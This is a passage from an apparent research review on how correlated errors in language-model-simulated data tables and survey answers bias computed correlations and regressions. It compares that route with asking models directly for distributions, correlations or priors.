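The effect of wrong values on a computed correlation depends on whether the errors in the two columns are related. If a model's errors in birth rates are unrelated to its errors in democracy scores, they make the relationship look weaker than it is. If it gets both figures wrong in the same countries and for the same reason, the errors can also make the relationship look stronger, reverse it, or create one where none exists.

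### A formula for the computed correlation

Let X be a country's real birth rate and Y its real democracy score, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, ρ, is then the average of X × Y across all countries. Rescale the simulated columns in the same way, and let *a* be the correlation between the simulated and real birth rates and *b* the same for the democracy scores. Each simulated value is part real value and part error:

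simulated X = *a*X + √(1 − *a*²) U

simulated Y = *b*Y + √(1 − *b*²) V

U and V are the errors, also rescaled, and *c* is the correlation between them. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each simulated column at 1.

The computed correlation is the average of simulated X × simulated Y, which has four terms. The first is *ab* times the average of X × Y, or ρ*ab*. Two others multiply a real value by an error, and they average out to zero if the errors are unrelated to the real values. The last one multiplies the two errors, which leaves

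computed correlation = ρ*ab* + *c*√((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for laboratory measurements, such as the amounts of two substances in blood. Statisticians have known since 1904 that independent errors shrink a correlation. The formula's second term is less familiar but probably matters more for language models.

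With their best prompt, Zabaleta and Lehman got an average correlation of 0.77 between simulated and real country indicators. If *a* and *b* are both 0.77, then *ab* is 0.593 and the square root is 0.407:

| Real correlation | Correlation between errors | Computed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.56 |

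The last row plausibly applies to birth rates and democracy. A model that overestimates a country's wealth may also put its birth rate too low and its democracy score too high.

When *a* and *b* are equal, the computed correlation is a weighted average of the real correlation, ρ, and the correlation between the errors, *c*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.77, the weights are 59% and 41%. The result is exactly right only if *c* equals ρ. Saccenti and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but it may be more likely with a language model. If the model fills gaps with guesses that reflect how the two variables usually go together, and that pattern is correct, *c* will be close to ρ. The table is then accurate partly because the model had already learned roughly how the variables are related.

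The formula also helps explain how a table of only moderately accurate values can give a better correlation than a direct estimate. If the errors are independent and the fidelity is 0.77, the computed correlation is off by 41% of the real one, ignoring chance variation, which is at most 0.41. Zabaleta and Lehman's direct estimates for countries were off by 0.483 on average. If the errors are shared, this limit no longer holds, and the computed correlation could be off by as much as 0.81.

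### More countries don't remove the bias

The standard error of a correlation *r* computed from *n* entities is roughly (1 − *r*²) ÷ √(*n* − 1). For 50 countries and a computed correlation of 0.36, this is 0.87 ÷ 7, or about 0.12, so most such tables would give a correlation between 0.24 and 0.48. With 5,000 entities the standard error would fall to about 0.01, but the results would still centre on 0.36, not 0.6.

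A large table can be more misleading than a small one. Suppose the two variables are unrelated and their errors correlate at 0.5. With 50 countries, the spurious correlation of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.14, so a careful user would probably dismiss it as chance. With 5,000 entities, the standard error falls to 0.014, and the same correlation looks like strong evidence of a relationship.

Asking for each cell several times and averaging the replies helps a little, because it removes the variation between replies and so raises *a* and *b*. It doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about Kenya every time.

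### How errors come to be shared

Even with a separate request for each cell, a model may infer both of a country's values from the same third fact. If it lacks reliable information about Eritrea's birth rate and democracy score, it may estimate both from the country's poverty level, and an error in that level then affects both cells.

A general reputation can have the same effect. A model that associates Denmark with good government may raise every Danish governance score a little, including those on which Denmark does less well. Something similar may happen in simulated survey answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete a 68-question survey about work. In the models' answers, 67% of the compared pairs of scales were too closely related to count as measuring different things, against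 33% in the human answers. The researchers hypothesize that a model takes a detailed profile to mean something like "hardworking" and then answers questions about quite different sides of work accordingly.

Errors can also be shared because the model returns typical values in place of individual ones. In the five-country example, suppose Arland and Belmark belong to one region, Corvia and Dunmar to another, and Estova to a third, and the model gives each country its region's average. The birth rates become 12.5, 12.5, 22.5, 22.5 and 30, and the scores become 8.5, 8.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 2. The correlation is now

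−80 ÷ √(225 × 29) ≈ −0.99

instead of −0.87, because averaging has removed the differences within regions that ran against the overall trend. The cells still look excellent, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the original values. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the errors are no longer unrelated to the real values. A country with fewer births than its neighbours always gets a figure that is too high.

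### Filling in one column from the other

In the extreme case, the model knows the birth rates but has no separate information about democracy, so it fills in the democracy scores with a rule of thumb, such as 12 minus 0.3 times the birth rate. The five scores are then 9, 7.5, 6, 4.5 and 3. They lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is −1 and the regression coefficient is −0.3, the same as in the rule. A weaker rule, such as 7 minus 0.05 times the birth rate, would also give a correlation of −1. Both rules would give this correlation even if birth rates and democracy were unrelated in reality.

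A check of individual values could easily miss this. The invented scores correlate with the real ones at 0.87, which, ignoring the sign, is also the real correlation between births and democracy. Anyone who checked only how well the scores matched would think the model knew a lot about each country's politics.

Real models also use other information and round their answers, so they wouldn't reach −1. But the closer a model comes to this procedure, the more the regression just returns the model's assumption about the relationship. The table makes that assumption look like evidence from many separate cases, though a one-line question could have asked for it directly.

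### What happens to regression coefficients

If a model places every democracy score half as far from the mean as it should be, the correlation doesn't change, but the regression coefficient in the five-country table shrinks from −0.3 to −0.15. If it does this to the birth rates instead, the coefficient doubles to −0.6. A model that avoids extreme values can therefore get the correlation right but the coefficient badly wrong.

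Random error in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains that this error usually also distorts the other coefficients in a regression with several predictors. Suppose only income affects birth rates, with a correlation of 0.7, and democracy correlates with income at 0.6. With real data, a regression on both gives democracy a coefficient of zero. If the income figures come from a model with a fidelity of 0.77 and independent errors, the coefficient for democracy becomes 0.22 (with all variables rescaled as before). The noisy income figures don't account for all of income's effect, so the regression attributes some of it to democracy.

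Errors that depend on a predictor are worse, because even small ones can bias the estimated relationship. *This human study did not involve human subjects* gives an example about donations by supporters of two parties. If the real averages are $20 and $24, and a model estimates the first $1 too low and the second $1 too high, the errors average zero but the difference between the parties grows from $4 to $6. The article also cites a test in which labels that were 90% accurate gave a regression estimate that was biased by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

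*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that such errors can push a coefficient in any direction and even change its sign. The errors also differ between models, so *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing a set of errors.

### Too little variation, too much agreement

Simulated surveys provide most of the evidence on these distortions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite earlier work in which simulated respondents matched human averages, but the effects computed from their answers did not match those found in human data. The problem persists in newer models.

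Generated answers vary too little compared with human ones. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the answers from a model called Socrates-DPO had a median spread of 0.49 times the human spread on survey outcomes it had not seen in training. The spread was too narrow for 92.4% of the outcomes, and for 28 of them the model gave every person the same answer, so no correlation could be computed. In the Lithuanian survey, the median model's answers to questions about work engagement had 0.47 times the human spread.

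The models' answers also agree with each other too much. Among the real employees, attitudes to change had an indirect effect of 0.16 on job performance through engagement. For the median model, the effect was 0.42. Seven other indirect effects were not significant in the human data, but four of them were significant when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė pooled the models' answers.

They also used the simulated answers to train regressions that predict performance, and tested them on real employees. A regression trained on human answers explained 28% of the variation. For 20 of the 37 models, the regression trained on the model's answers did worse than predicting the average score for everyone. Those 20 included the model whose answers were closest to the human ones overall. Regressions trained on the answers of four other models matched the human result.

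At least one effect was about the right size. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the job role in a profile, from manager to non-manager or the reverse, the model's answers moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. The profile supplied the job role, so the model had to generate only the answers. For the relationship between engagement and performance, the model generated both variables, so the same errors could affect both.

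*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same pattern in American politics. It compared simulated and human answers from three surveys on topics such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated answers as in the human ones, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, but it was also the only model that answered all the questions in one request, so the difference may be due to either the model or the procedure.

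Common remedies, such as a higher temperature or a life story for each simulated person, lower these correlations, but Bang and colleagues found that they do so mostly by adding noise. With the open model Qwen and life stories, the correlations between issues were 1.02 times the human level after the answers were adjusted to match real totals for each party. But the simulated people were less than half as consistent as real ones when they answered the same question twice. The noise had roughly offset the excess correlation, so a user who checked only the correlation would have missed both faults.

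The researchers' remedy gives each simulated person lasting values and random departures from their party's positions. On the same test, the correlations were 110% of the human level and the consistency was 95%. However, the departures come from the researchers' theory of how people form opinions, and they chose the settings using real answers to one survey. The better correlations are therefore not evidence that the model itself had learned how the opinions are correlated.

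All of this concerns simulated people, who have no real opinions for the model to recall. Tables of countries may be less affected, because a model that can recall a figure such as Kenya's birth rate guesses less. The risk is greatest for little-known countries, where the model guesses most often.

### How much depends on the analyst's choices

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* estimated the correlation between two psychological scales under 252 combinations of settings. These varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or one by one. The estimates ranged widely, but their average was 0.21, close to the human correlation of 0.26, so the combinations had no large common bias even though any single estimate could be far off.

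Choosing the combination with the most accurate cells wouldn't have helped. Combinations that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to estimate the correlation between the scales less accurately. This tendency was weak (0.24), and for the other scale it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Still, it would be expected if some settings make the cells more accurate but also make their errors more alike.

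The human correlations are uncertain because they come from only 85 people. When the study split these people into two random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human ones by 0.26, only slightly more. Some of the apparent error therefore comes from sampling error in the human data. That doesn't explain the spread between combinations, because they all simulated the same 85 people. The spread was also just as wide at temperature 0, where repeated replies vary least.

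The second half of the study repeated a well-known 2023 simulation of American voters. In the original, the strengths of the relationships between survey questions correlated at 0.72 with those in the human data. In the repetition, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 53 usable combinations of model and settings. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal details did best, but the same combination had been in the worst third for the two psychological scales.

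### Checks on a simulated table

The simplest precaution is to request each cell in a separate conversation. A user can then build a second table by requesting both values together, and compare the two correlations. If the second is much stronger, the model has probably been fitting one value to the other. But when Bang and colleagues drew each of the open models' answers separately, correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.6 to 3.2 times too strong. Splitting up a questionnaire can also change the answers. For one of the five models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this way, a separate request for each scale moved the average scores by 1.26 standard deviations. They didn't test whether the correlations became more realistic.

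A clearer test of whether a model recalls a value or infers it is to shuffle the democracy scores, so that Sweden's prompt might contain Eritrea's score, and ask for each country's birth rate. If the model recalls the birth rates, they will depend on the country names and have almost no correlation with the shuffled scores, whereas inferred rates will follow the scores. The user can also ask about an invented country, such as Arland. The model can't recall Arland's birth rate, so if it gives a high one after reading that Arland's democracy score is 2, the answer shows what it would assume about a real country it knows little about.

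A second model is a limited check on the first because both can make the same errors. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compared errors in regression coefficients that models had estimated directly. Across 34 coefficients, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.96, partly because both models gave the coefficient a variable would have on its own even when the regression included other variables. These were errors in stated relationships, and errors in cells may be less alike. But in the Lithuanian survey, where models did generate cells, the averaged answers of all 37 models resembled the human data less than any single model's did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think the averaging kept the models' shared errors and removed the differences between people.

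The best check is to look up the real values for a random sample of the entities. The sample has to be random, because the cells for famous countries are probably better than the rest. It gives estimates of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the formula then works backwards:

ρ = (computed correlation − *c*√((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))) ÷ *ab*

For a computed correlation of 0.56, with *a* and *b* at 0.77 and *c* at 0.5, this correction recovers the real 0.6. But with 15 checked countries, the standard error of *c* is about 0.20, which alone adds an uncertainty of 0.14 to the corrected correlation. The correlation computed from the 15 pairs of real values the user now has carries a standard error of only about 0.17, so the other 35 simulated rows add little. Saccenti and colleagues also warn that corrected correlations vary more from sample to sample and can come out above 1.

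Checked values can also mislead if the user chooses a prompt by how well it does on them and then reports that same result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* tests this. The combination of settings that did best on half of the 85 people missed the correlation by 0.003 in that half and by 0.381 in the other. Results were much more consistent for the 500 voters in the second part of the study, where the best combination scored 0.877 on one half and 0.804 on the other.

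Other corrections estimate the bias without a formula for the errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes two of them, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In a simple version, the user computes the regression coefficient from the whole simulated table and gets, say, −0.40. For the checked countries, the simulated values give −0.42 and the real ones give −0.30. The simulated coefficient is too steep by 0.12, so the corrected estimate is −0.28. This works whatever caused the errors, as long as the checked countries are a fair sample. The gain in precision over using the real values alone depends on how good the simulated values are and may be modest.

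Most corrections of this kind need some correct values. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes one that uses random splits of the data instead, and compares it to an older method for experiments that repeats the measurement and uses the second result to correct the first. The older method works only if the errors in the two measurements are independent. A model asked twice for Kenya's birth rate will often make the same mistake both times, so repeating the requests would correct for the variation between replies but not for the errors they share.

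## When is the direct answer as good or better?

A model that estimates a relationship directly doesn't write out any data, so the errors that distort a simulated dataset can't affect its estimate. Most of the evidence in favour of direct estimates concerns statistics about populations, such as the share of Americans who agree with a statement. Models usually describe a population better than they simulate its members one at a time. They have also stated some correlations quite accurately, at least between personality questions.

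### Describing a population and imitating it

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three ways of getting a distribution from a model. In a simple test, the prompt gives the probability that a biased coin lands heads. The first method measures the model's next-token probabilities for "H" and "T", which a user could estimate by asking for a single flip many times. The second asks for 30 flips in one reply, and the third asks the model to state the probabilities. The next-token probabilities were far from those in the prompt, while the 30 flips and the stated probabilities were both much closer.

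The 30 flips probably came out better because the model had its earlier flips in context and could balance them. Jang and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-4o. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares. If 70% should be A and 30% B, but every draw is A, the error is (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.3. When they asked for one draw per request, eight prompts, including two that had the model reason first, gave average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked for a list of draws in one reply, the error was 0.03. Separate requests are therefore a bad way to produce random draws, though they are useful for a table of facts.

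Meister and colleagues then turned to real opinions. They used 100 questions about American life, 100 on which countries strongly disagree, and ratings of 235 books by 346 people. The model had to reproduce the answers of a group, such as Democrats. The prompt gave either the group's name alone or the name and the group's real answers to five similar questions. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the two routes the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and define it as

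gap = (error of 30 simulated answers ÷ error of the stated distribution) − 1

| Model | Error when stated | Error of 30 simulated answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |

Part of the gap comes from the small number of answers. Even 30 perfect draws from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115. If this error is independent of the model's own and the two combine as random errors usually do, 30 perfect draws from GPT-4's stated distribution would have an average error of about √(0.229² + 0.115²) ≈ 0.26. The small number of answers therefore accounts for roughly half of GPT-4's gap and most of GPT-3.5's. For Claude 3 Opus, the same calculation gives 0.25, well below the measured 0.325, so most of its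 gap seems to have another cause.

The stated distributions were better than the simulated ones, but they weren't good. Assigning every answer an equal share would produce an error of 0.363. On the American and book questions, people who guessed how a group would answer had an error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's smaller error encouraging, since people are poor judges of what the other party thinks and nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses.

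Next-token probabilities were the least accurate method. GPT-4's error with them was 0.550, much higher than the error from giving each answer an equal share. Researchers had often used these probabilities to judge how well a model represents a group, so they would have underestimated what the models could do.

### Training that narrows the answers

A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues found that this later training makes models worse at sampling. They tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have released every stage. Its average error on five simple distributions was 0.236 before instruction training. The error rose to 0.321 after the model learned from example replies, 0.411 after it learned to prefer the better of two replies, and 0.442 after it received rewards for correct answers.

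Instruction training seems to make models worse at sampling in a way that other kinds of further training don't. The open model Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.203 before instruction training and 0.540 after it. A version trained instead on trillions of extra tokens without instructions had an error of 0.168. The models weren't reliable samplers before instruction training either, so it amplifies an existing weakness.

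Jang and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for single answers does best by repeating its best answer. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this repetition. For some of their distributions, the model favoured one option so strongly that it would need a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

Jang and colleagues tested whether simulation does better where the model's information about a population is poor, using the 25 survey questions, out of 100, that GPT-4o described least accurately. The described distributions still had a lower error (0.339) than the simulated respondents (0.494), even though choosing the questions this way biased the comparison against the descriptions.

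For users who need a separate answer from each simulated person, the same researchers shuffled the answer options and varied the wording between requests. This lowered the error over all 100 questions from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the error of a single request for the whole distribution.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to remove the gap through training. Their method has a model answer the same prompt 64 times and compares the results with the distribution stated in the prompt. Each answer's reward is twice the difference between its target share and its share of the other 63 answers. Suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time, but 90% of the other flips are heads. Another heads gets a reward of 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4, and a tails gets 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4, so training makes the model produce more of whichever answer is too rare.

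Training a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights took about one hour on one graphics processor. With the error of a perfect sampler subtracted, the typical error on 100 distributions of kinds not in the training fell from 0.589 to 0.376. The results were better on tasks closer to surveys. After training on opinion questions and draws from an urn, error fell by 80–92% on new prompts of both kinds and by 61–72% on book preferences, which were not in the training. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 2.1 points.

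Better sampling doesn't give a model better knowledge of a population. In most of these tests, the prompt stated the correct shares. Arabi and colleagues also tested prompts that left the shares out, so the model had to work them out from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. The error still fell by 56–69%, but for the opinion questions, the model may have learned the target distribution from similar questions during training.

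The same small model is a counterexample to the rule that describing a distribution works better than drawing from it. For five of the six kinds of distribution tested, it could nearly always repeat the kind and parameters specified in the prompt. But when it wrote out the probabilities of the outcomes, they were as wrong as its draws. Here it is better to combine the two routes by having the model name the distribution and ordinary software compute the probabilities and draw from them.

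### Models trained on human behaviour

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both routes on newer models, using economic games and a personality survey. They measured how far one would have to move the model's answers, on average, to match the human distribution. For the games, they put all moves on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the distances for players' first moves:

| Model | Simulated players | Stated distribution |
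|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B-DPO (trained on survey data) | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| OSim-8B (trained on human interactions) | 21.9 | 11.9 |
| Centaur-70B (trained on psychology experiments) | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The simulated players got only the rules, so any variety in their choices had to come from the model's own randomness. Their choices seem to have varied very little. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much money to share, the results of all nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were exactly the same distance from the human results, 25.8, probably because each model shared the same amount every time.

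Centaur, by contrast, did better on all nine tasks by simulating answers than by stating their distribution. Its simulated answers varied almost as much as human ones, while its stated distributions were the worst of any model's overall. It also got only 37.7% of questions from an economics contest right, compared with 65.8% for Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. Training on people's choices may have made it better at acting like a participant but worse at answering questions about participants.

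Of the four models trained on behaviour that Huang and colleagues tested both ways, only Centaur clearly did better by simulating. For the other three, simulation was ahead in 13 of 27 comparisons, although the paper says that models trained on behaviour tend to do better by simulating.

What the model knew about each person mattered too. In three of the tasks, it predicted answers to a personality survey with a five-point scale. The table gives the average distances for the 13 general models that Huang and colleagues tested both ways:

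| What the simulation used about each person | Simulated answers | Stated distribution | Models that did better by stating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and similar details | 0.86 | 0.42 | 13 of 13 |
| The person's earlier answers | 0.50 | 0.42 | 13 of 13 |
| All 49 other answers | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1 of 13 |

For comparison, a fresh sample of real people would differ from the human results by about 0.26. With only a few personal details, the model gave too many people the same answer. With 49 real answers for each person, the differences between people came from the data, and simulation did slightly better. The prompt then contained enough to identify a particular answer, as it does when it names a country.

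### Two distributions don't make a correlation

All of these results concern one variable at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about relationships between variables. Suppose a model correctly estimates that half of a population supports a carbon tax and half supports stricter gun laws. The correlation between the two opinions could still be anything from −1 to 1. To find it, a user would need the shares of people who support both, neither, or only one, and the models in these studies were not asked for those.

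A difference between groups is easier to get, because the user can ask for each group's distribution and compare them. But a model can exaggerate what it associates with a group. In the book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected, 33% of Democrats said they were very unlikely to read a given book. When the prompt gave only the group's name, the models' estimates averaged 13%. Including real answers to similar questions in the prompt made the error much smaller.

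### Correlations between personality questions

The best evidence that a model can state a correlation comes from Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*. They chose 249 pairs of statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". A third of the pairs had correlations below −0.2, a third above 0.2, and the rest in between.

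GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus estimated every pair three times. The prompt included an offer of a tip and instructions to identify relevant traits and earlier research, reason step by step, and consider arguments against their own estimate. These were direct estimates because the models wrote out their reasoning but did not list respondents. For comparison, 254 members of the public and 272 academics in psychology and related fields typically estimated 30 pairs each.

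The researchers also tested PersonalityMap, a specialised network that two of them had built and trained on nearly a million other pairs. The middle column below gives the average error of a single person or a single run of a model. The last column uses the median estimate for each pair, which pools at least 16 people but only three runs of each language model.

| Source of the estimates | Average error | Correlation with the real values |
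|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Claude 3 Opus had a lower average error than about 95% of the academics, and GPT-4o had a lower one than about 70%. Claude 3 Opus also certainly did better than always answering zero would. That answer would be off by more than 0.2 on two thirds of the pairs, so its average error would be more than 0.13 and probably much more.

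Pooling many people's estimates changed the ranking, because their mistakes partly cancelled out. The pooled estimates followed the real correlations more closely than either language model's did. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models' estimates reflected the usual size of such correlations well, while people were better at telling which pairs are more strongly related. If so, the models' low average error overstates how informative their estimates were about any particular pair.

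The errors of 0.11 and 0.14 are still far below those of the direct estimates for animals and countries. The models were larger than GPT-4o-mini and were prompted to reason, and either could explain part of the difference. The subject probably helped too. Much of the relationship between two personality statements can be inferred from their meaning, whereas the label "Population ages 45-49, male" doesn't suggest how that variable relates to democracy. Schoenegger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned sentence model, far smaller than GPT-4o, accurately predicted correlations between survey questions. Psychologists have also written a great deal about the traits behind personality statements.

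### When the calculation makes the answer worse

Political attitudes offer a rough comparison. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* had GPT-4o predict one answer from another and calculated 2,016 correlations from the predictions. These correlated at 0.80 with the real correlations among 376 Americans, about the same as for the directly stated personality correlations.

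But GPT-4o's correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the human ones ran from −0.65 to 0.76. The calculation itself probably caused much of this. Each correlation used only five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement. Suppose that for answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model predicts 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The correlation between the two lists is

4 ÷ √(10 × 2) ≈ 0.89

Suppose these predictions are exactly right on average and real people spread evenly over the five answers to both statements. The correlation among real people would be only 0.4, because individuals differ widely from the average. The five predictions leave out that variation, so even a well-informed model would seem to exaggerate the correlation. The outside analysis made the estimate worse by treating the model's best guesses as individual people's answers. A direct question could have avoided the problem,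 but the researchers didn't ask one.

The attitude results also suggest that direct estimates needn't depend on similar wording. The strength of GPT-4o's associations correlated only 0.12 with the statements' similarity in meaning. Among the human participants, support for action on climate change correlated 0.58 with the belief that more guns are bad for society. These two statements have little in common, but people writing about American politics often put them together.

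### Asking for a prior

Some statisticians want an estimate of a relationship together with its uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the data come in. Experts can supply this prior, and researchers have tried asking language models for it instead.

The results in *Had enough of experts?* by Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) were mixed at best. An earlier project had interviewed six psychologists about typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields, and Selby and colleagues put similar questions to language models. For effect sizes, most models' priors were centred on small effects of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4's was centred on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the experts'. GPT-4's had a single symmetrical peak, while the other models'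 priors put most of the weight at the two ends of the range. Telling a model to play an expert in a particular field made no noticeable difference.

These questions were about a whole field rather than a particular pair of variables. Selby and colleagues also tried a more concrete subject, the temperature and rainfall on a typical December day in 25 cities. They found that, in many cases, two days of real data were enough for a simple statistical model to predict the weather better than the language model's prior.

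Filling in missing data didn't work well either. Selby and colleagues deleted some values from 64 public datasets and had Llama 2 and Mistral models replace them using the other values in the same row. Most of the models were less accurate than a method that fills each gap with the column's average or most common value. Most rows described unnamed items, such as individual steel plates, whose properties a model can't recall. Some column names, including some in the dataset on steel plate faults, also meant little without further explanation.

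Later work has used both methods to get priors. According to Selby and colleagues, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi asked a model for several normal distributions and combined them, while Gouk and Gao had a model generate artificial data and derived the prior from it. Regression coefficients are especially hard to get by asking directly. The two models in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* tended to fail to account for the other variables in the regression. Software working on a table of accurate values wouldn't make this mistake.

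*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* found that models know little about US population statistics. When a model lacks this knowledge, neither asking it directly nor having it write out the data first is likely to be accurate. A user who gets a bad distribution by asking directly has no reason to expect that simulating people will supply the missing information.

### What seems to decide which route is better

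How people write about a relationship probably matters most when the model is asked for it directly. People write a great deal about personality traits and political attitudes together, often indicating which traits go with which attitudes, but few discuss how the number of men aged 45–49 relates to democracy across fifty countries. Even for a familiar relationship, the text may support a different figure from the one the user wants, for example when the user wants a coefficient that holds other variables fixed.

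Having the model write out the data first works better when the cases have names, because a model can recall facts about Kenya but has to invent the opinions of an unnamed Democrat aged 40. Giving the model real information about each person makes this approach more competitive with asking directly, as the personality survey showed.

Instruction training matters mainly for unnamed cases. It makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which is acceptable in a table of facts but not in a simulated sample. For a sample, Meister and colleagues recommend asking the model to state the distribution and using other software to make the random draws. Training like that of Arabi and colleagues could make this unnecessary, but so far they have tested it only on a very small model.

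No study has separately varied whether the cases are named and whether the relationship is widely discussed. The country experiments used named countries and obscure relationships, while the survey experiments used unnamed respondents and widely discussed opinions. The relationship between national income and life expectancy has both named cases and a large literature, so a model might do well whether it answers directly or writes out the data first.

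## Can the relationship be recovered without a table or a stated number?

A user can ask the model many small questions whose answers depend on a correlation, then infer the correlation from the answers. Researchers have estimated correlations this way. A user can also ignore the answers and train a probe on the model's hidden states, but the main probe experiments recover single values and facts, so they are less direct evidence about relationships.

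### Which patient is more similar?

Kabus and colleagues worried that a model asked directly for a medical correlation may repeat a number from one study, and may not use that number when it makes a decision. They therefore treated the model like a participant in a psychology experiment and inferred the correlation from its choices. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and variables from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease) and multiple sclerosis.

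Each question describes three invented patients. In the example below, FEV1 is the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, and diffusing capacity measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. All values are in standard deviations from the population mean.

| Patient | FEV1 | Diffusing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | missing |
| 2 | 0.5 | missing |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

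The model is prompted to infer the two missing values and then reply only with the number of the patient more similar to Patient 3. Patient 1 is more similar on FEV1 alone. But if the model infers those values from a positive correlation between the two variables, Patient 2 will have the higher diffusing capacity and be more similar to Patient 3.

If the model assumes a correlation of ρ, its best guesses for the missing values are −0.5ρ and 0.5ρ. Call Patient 3's two values x and y. Comparing the distances shows that Patient 3 is closer to Patient 2 whenever

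x + ρy > 0

With a correlation of 0.6, the sum is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the model should choose Patient 2. With a correlation of 0.1, the sum is −0.1, so it should choose Patient 1. This one answer shows only whether the assumed correlation is above 0.2. Kabus and colleagues therefore varied x and y over a grid from −1.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. They collected three answers at each point, and up to six if the first three disagreed.

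### From choices to a correlation

They then fitted a logistic regression to the answers:

chance of choosing Patient 2 = h(β₀ + β₁x + β₂y)

Here h is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The ratio of the slopes, β₂ ÷ β₁, measures how much one unit of the second variable counts compared with one unit of the first. For a model that follows the simple rule above, the ratio is exactly ρ.

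Real models may give more weight to one variable than the other when they judge similarity. Suppose the assumed correlation is 0.6, but the model gives FEV1 twice as much weight as diffusing capacity. The ratio is then 0.3. If the questions swap the variables, so that all three patients have a diffusing capacity and only Patient 3 has an FEV1, the ratio is 1.2. Neither ratio is correct, but their product is 0.36, and the square root of that is 0.6. This is why Kabus and colleagues asked in both orders and multiplied the ratios. Multiplying also cancels any difference in the variables' scales, and the sign comes from the slopes.

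Multiplying doesn't help if the model discounts whichever variable appears only once. If it gives that variable half the weight in both orders, both ratios and the estimate are 0.3. The derivation by Kabus and colleagues includes such a discount. They assume that the model treats Patient 3's first value as a noisy measurement and uses the second value to improve it. In their formulas, the second value never gets more weight than the first. If the noise were as large as the variation between patients, an assumed correlation of 0.6 would come out as 0.37.

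If the assumptions hold, the estimates should therefore be too close to zero. But the prompt may push them away from zero, because it includes the claim that clinical variables "tend to be highly correlated".

### Steady answers and correct answers

The method gave correlations of 0.68 to 0.73 among three measures of how forcefully patients can breathe out. Correlations for multiple sclerosis were weaker; the strongest was 0.40, between a timed walk and the volume of damaged brain tissue. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, produced a similar pattern with slightly weaker correlations.

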